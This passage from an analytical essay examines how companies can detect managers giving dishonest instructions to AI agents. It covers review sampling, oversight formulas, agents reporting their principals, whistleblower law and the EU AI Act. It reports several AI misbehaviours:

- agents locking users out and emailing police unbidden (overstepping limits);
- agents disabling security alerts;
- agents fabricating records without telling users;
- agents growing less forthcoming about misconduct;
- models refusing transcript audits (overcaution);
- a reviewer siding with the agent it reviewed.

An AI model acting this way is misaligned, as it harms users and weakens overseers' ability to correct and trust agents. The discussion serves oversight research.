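Random readings also help deter managers. If people read only flagged cases, a manager who learned which wording the software flags could avoid it and run no risk. With 51 random readings a day, he still runs about a 0.2% risk per request. In the inspection game, that is far too low to stop someone who cares only about money. Random reading deters more when one report also leads to a search of the manager's old requests.

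### Which tasks need a person most

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, tries to derive the best allocation of review mathematically. His Minimum Sufficient Oversight Principle is to spend as little as possible on governing delegated work while still meeting a quality target. He measures the agent's competence at each kind of task by σ, the share of its work that is right before anyone corrects it. The cost of oversight rises with the square of how much work the agent handles, so doubling the amount quadruples the cost. The solution assigns each kind of task an amount of supervised delegation proportional to

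σ × √(σ(1 − σ))

The formula peaks when the agent gets 75% of its work right. Azevedo's explanation is that review achieves little when most of the work needs redoing, and rarely finds anything when nearly all of it is correct. That is a sensible guide to where reviewers' time is most useful. Read literally, though, the formula sets how much work to delegate, and it would give an agent that is right 99% of the time less than a third as much work as one that is right 75% of the time. It's hard to see why a company would want that.

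Azevedo's warning about what he calls masking is more useful. Suppose an agent gets 67% of its work right and a reviewer fixes 70% of the errors. The finished work is then 90% correct, and anyone who looks only at that will think the agent is much better than it is. The same could happen with dishonest requests. If the compliance officer quietly restores the booking dates each quarter, the accounts will be clean and the company may conclude that its managers are honest. To avoid this, the company should count the original requests as well as the harm that remained after someone stepped in.

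He also gives a formula for the smallest share of work that reviewers must check to reach a target accuracy. If an agent gets 55% right, the target is 80%, and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the work they check, they have to check at least 85% of it. Reviewers with a 13.6% catch rate, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment on dangerous commands, couldn't reach the target even by checking everything.

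Azevedo recommends correcting work early in a chain, because an error near the start spreads to everything after it. For dishonest requests, this favours reading the manager's original instruction over what the fifth agent received. But his evidence comes from simulations and one partly reconstructed software workflow, and the agents in them don't adapt to the reviewer, whereas a dishonest manager would.

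The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes a less mathematical approach. Because people can't approve every action an agent takes, it recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Microsoft's response to a US government consultation proposed escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions, and the Consensus cites that response as a sign that approving each action is already proving difficult.

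The report also cites Singapore's framework for agents, which lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. The sales manager's request could meet the third, since moving fourteen orders across the end of a quarter is unusual. The fourth wouldn't help, because the sales manager is the user and would set the limits himself.

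Bengio and colleagues want companies to relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This makes sense for errors, but an agent's reliability is not evidence that its principal is honest. If anything, a dishonest manager benefits when the agent needs fewer approvals. A company could avoid this by keeping some checkpoints, such as approval for changes to a closed accounting period, however good the agent's record is.

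### Agents that report their principals

The agent already reads every request before any harm is done, so in principle it could be the observer. It also could not lose a job for reporting a request.

Some current models are fairly good at refusing blatantly unethical requests, but reporting them is harder and less settled. The best-known example is Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. It sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the police and journalists in tests that gave it broad access to a computer, strong evidence of serious wrongdoing and instructions to act boldly. Agrawal and colleagues later studied this behaviour across several companies' models in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) and found that its frequency varied widely between models. It was more common when the instructions encouraged the agent to act morally, and less common when the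 task was more complex or the agent had more tools and a clearer workflow.

These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the results make it hard to rely on agents to report misconduct on their own initiative, because the same model might report a fraud under one set of instructions and ignore it under another. The Avalon-M1 results raise the same concern, because those agents kept recognising misconduct as training continued but mostly told people about it less and less.

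Agents also make mistakes that would matter if they were used as informants. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one that turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. Other agents fabricated replacement records without telling the user. An agent's caution can also hinder oversight. When Hall and Thompson asked two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, to audit transcripts of misbehaving agents, both refused. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

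The strongest argument against letting agents contact outsiders is that they would raise too many false alarms. If 1,000 employees each made ten honest requests a day, an agent that wrongly suspected one in 100 would make about 100 false reports a day, and a popular model would make the same mistakes in every company that used it. An agent also can't easily tell a real fraud from a training exercise or from a lawyer preparing a defence. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks the model to more or less rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation for now. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

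The argument for letting agents report unethical requests is that a refusal alone doesn't protect shareholders who lose money when the manager simply finds another tool. If agents became much better at judging these cases, an absolute ban on reporting would be hard to defend, especially where the harm was severe and the company itself was the principal.

For an ordinary employer, internal reporting seems the best compromise. The company would tell staff that the agent sends certain requests, such as changes to closed accounts, to a compliance officer, who decides what they mean. The agent would then work like other screening software, with the advantage of knowing the context. But some honest staff would stop asking it sensitive questions, including whether something they had been told to do was legal, and dishonest staff would have another reason to use a private chatbot.

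### Placing observers or protecting the ones already there

Some colleagues see dishonest requests even though monitoring isn't their job. One example is the finance colleague copied into the sales manager's thread. The company pays nothing extra for her to observe, so it could try to make people like her more willing to report instead of paying new observers.

Suppose such colleagues see 5% of the ten unethical requests a day, recognise 80% of those, and report one in five that they recognise. If better protection doubled their reporting rate to 40%, the company would gain about 20 reports a year. Reading a random 5% of requests would produce about 50 reports a year for $250,000 in labour, or $5,000 each. Protection would therefore cost less per report than random reading if it cost less than $100,000 a year. Having people read the cases that software flags would be much better than either,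 producing about 900 reports a year for $55,000 in labour, plus the cost of the software.

That comparison favours screening partly because it counts only what passes through company systems. Software can't see what a manager's chatbot at home suggested, but a colleague may hear him boast about it. A colleague may also know what a vague request to "tidy up the quarter" means in that team, when software may not. Screening itself often relies on colleagues, because the officer who reads flagged cases needs them to explain the context, and they won't do so if they are frightened.

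Whether the law protects her depends mainly on what the manager asked for and where she works. It doesn't matter much that he asked an AI.

In the EU, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, including financial services, consumer protection and data protection. Workers need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen, so a worker who reports a request made to an AI agent may be protected even if the agent refused it. Companies with at least 50 workers must provide an internal reporting channel. If an employer punishes someone who has reported, it must prove that it had another reason. National laws can go further than the directive, and many do.

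UK law protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, among other things, a crime or a breach of a legal obligation. The wrongdoing can be past, present or likely, and workers are protected even if they tell only their employer. Backdating orders to earn a bonus could well be false accounting.

The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud or certain other frauds to a supervisor, someone at the company with authority to investigate, or the federal government. It would probably cover the finance colleague if the manager's orders affected a listed company's published revenue. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that employees suing under the act don't have to prove the employer meant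 to retaliate. If the company weren't listed, she would depend largely on state law.

All three systems leave out some requests that observers in the experiments flagged. Guilt-laden messages to customers who want to cancel may be unethical without breaking a law. A company can fill this gap by promising not to punish anyone who reports in good faith, whether or not the conduct was illegal. Legal protection also comes late. It usually means compensation after a dispute, and until then the colleague still has to work with the manager's friends.

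### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight and logging mainly for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some public services. A general assistant that edits sales records would usually fall outside that class. The software that monitors the sales manager might fall within it, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of people at work. An employer that screens staff requests for dishonesty could therefore have more duties for the screening software than for the agent.

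High-risk systems must allow people to oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override or disregard its output, and stop it. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For screening software, this is consistent with having a trained officer decide whether a flag is meaningful.

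It fits the problem of dishonest principals less well, because the Act doesn't generally require the overseer to be independent of the person who gave the instruction. If the sales manager's agent counted as high-risk, the company might comply by making him its trained overseer.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and employers that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Logs from October would therefore still be available to an auditor in January. The Act doesn't require anyone to read every log, or require the logs to contain the full text of every instruction.

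These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and staff monitoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Data protection law already applies to staff monitoring, whether or not the software counts as high-risk.
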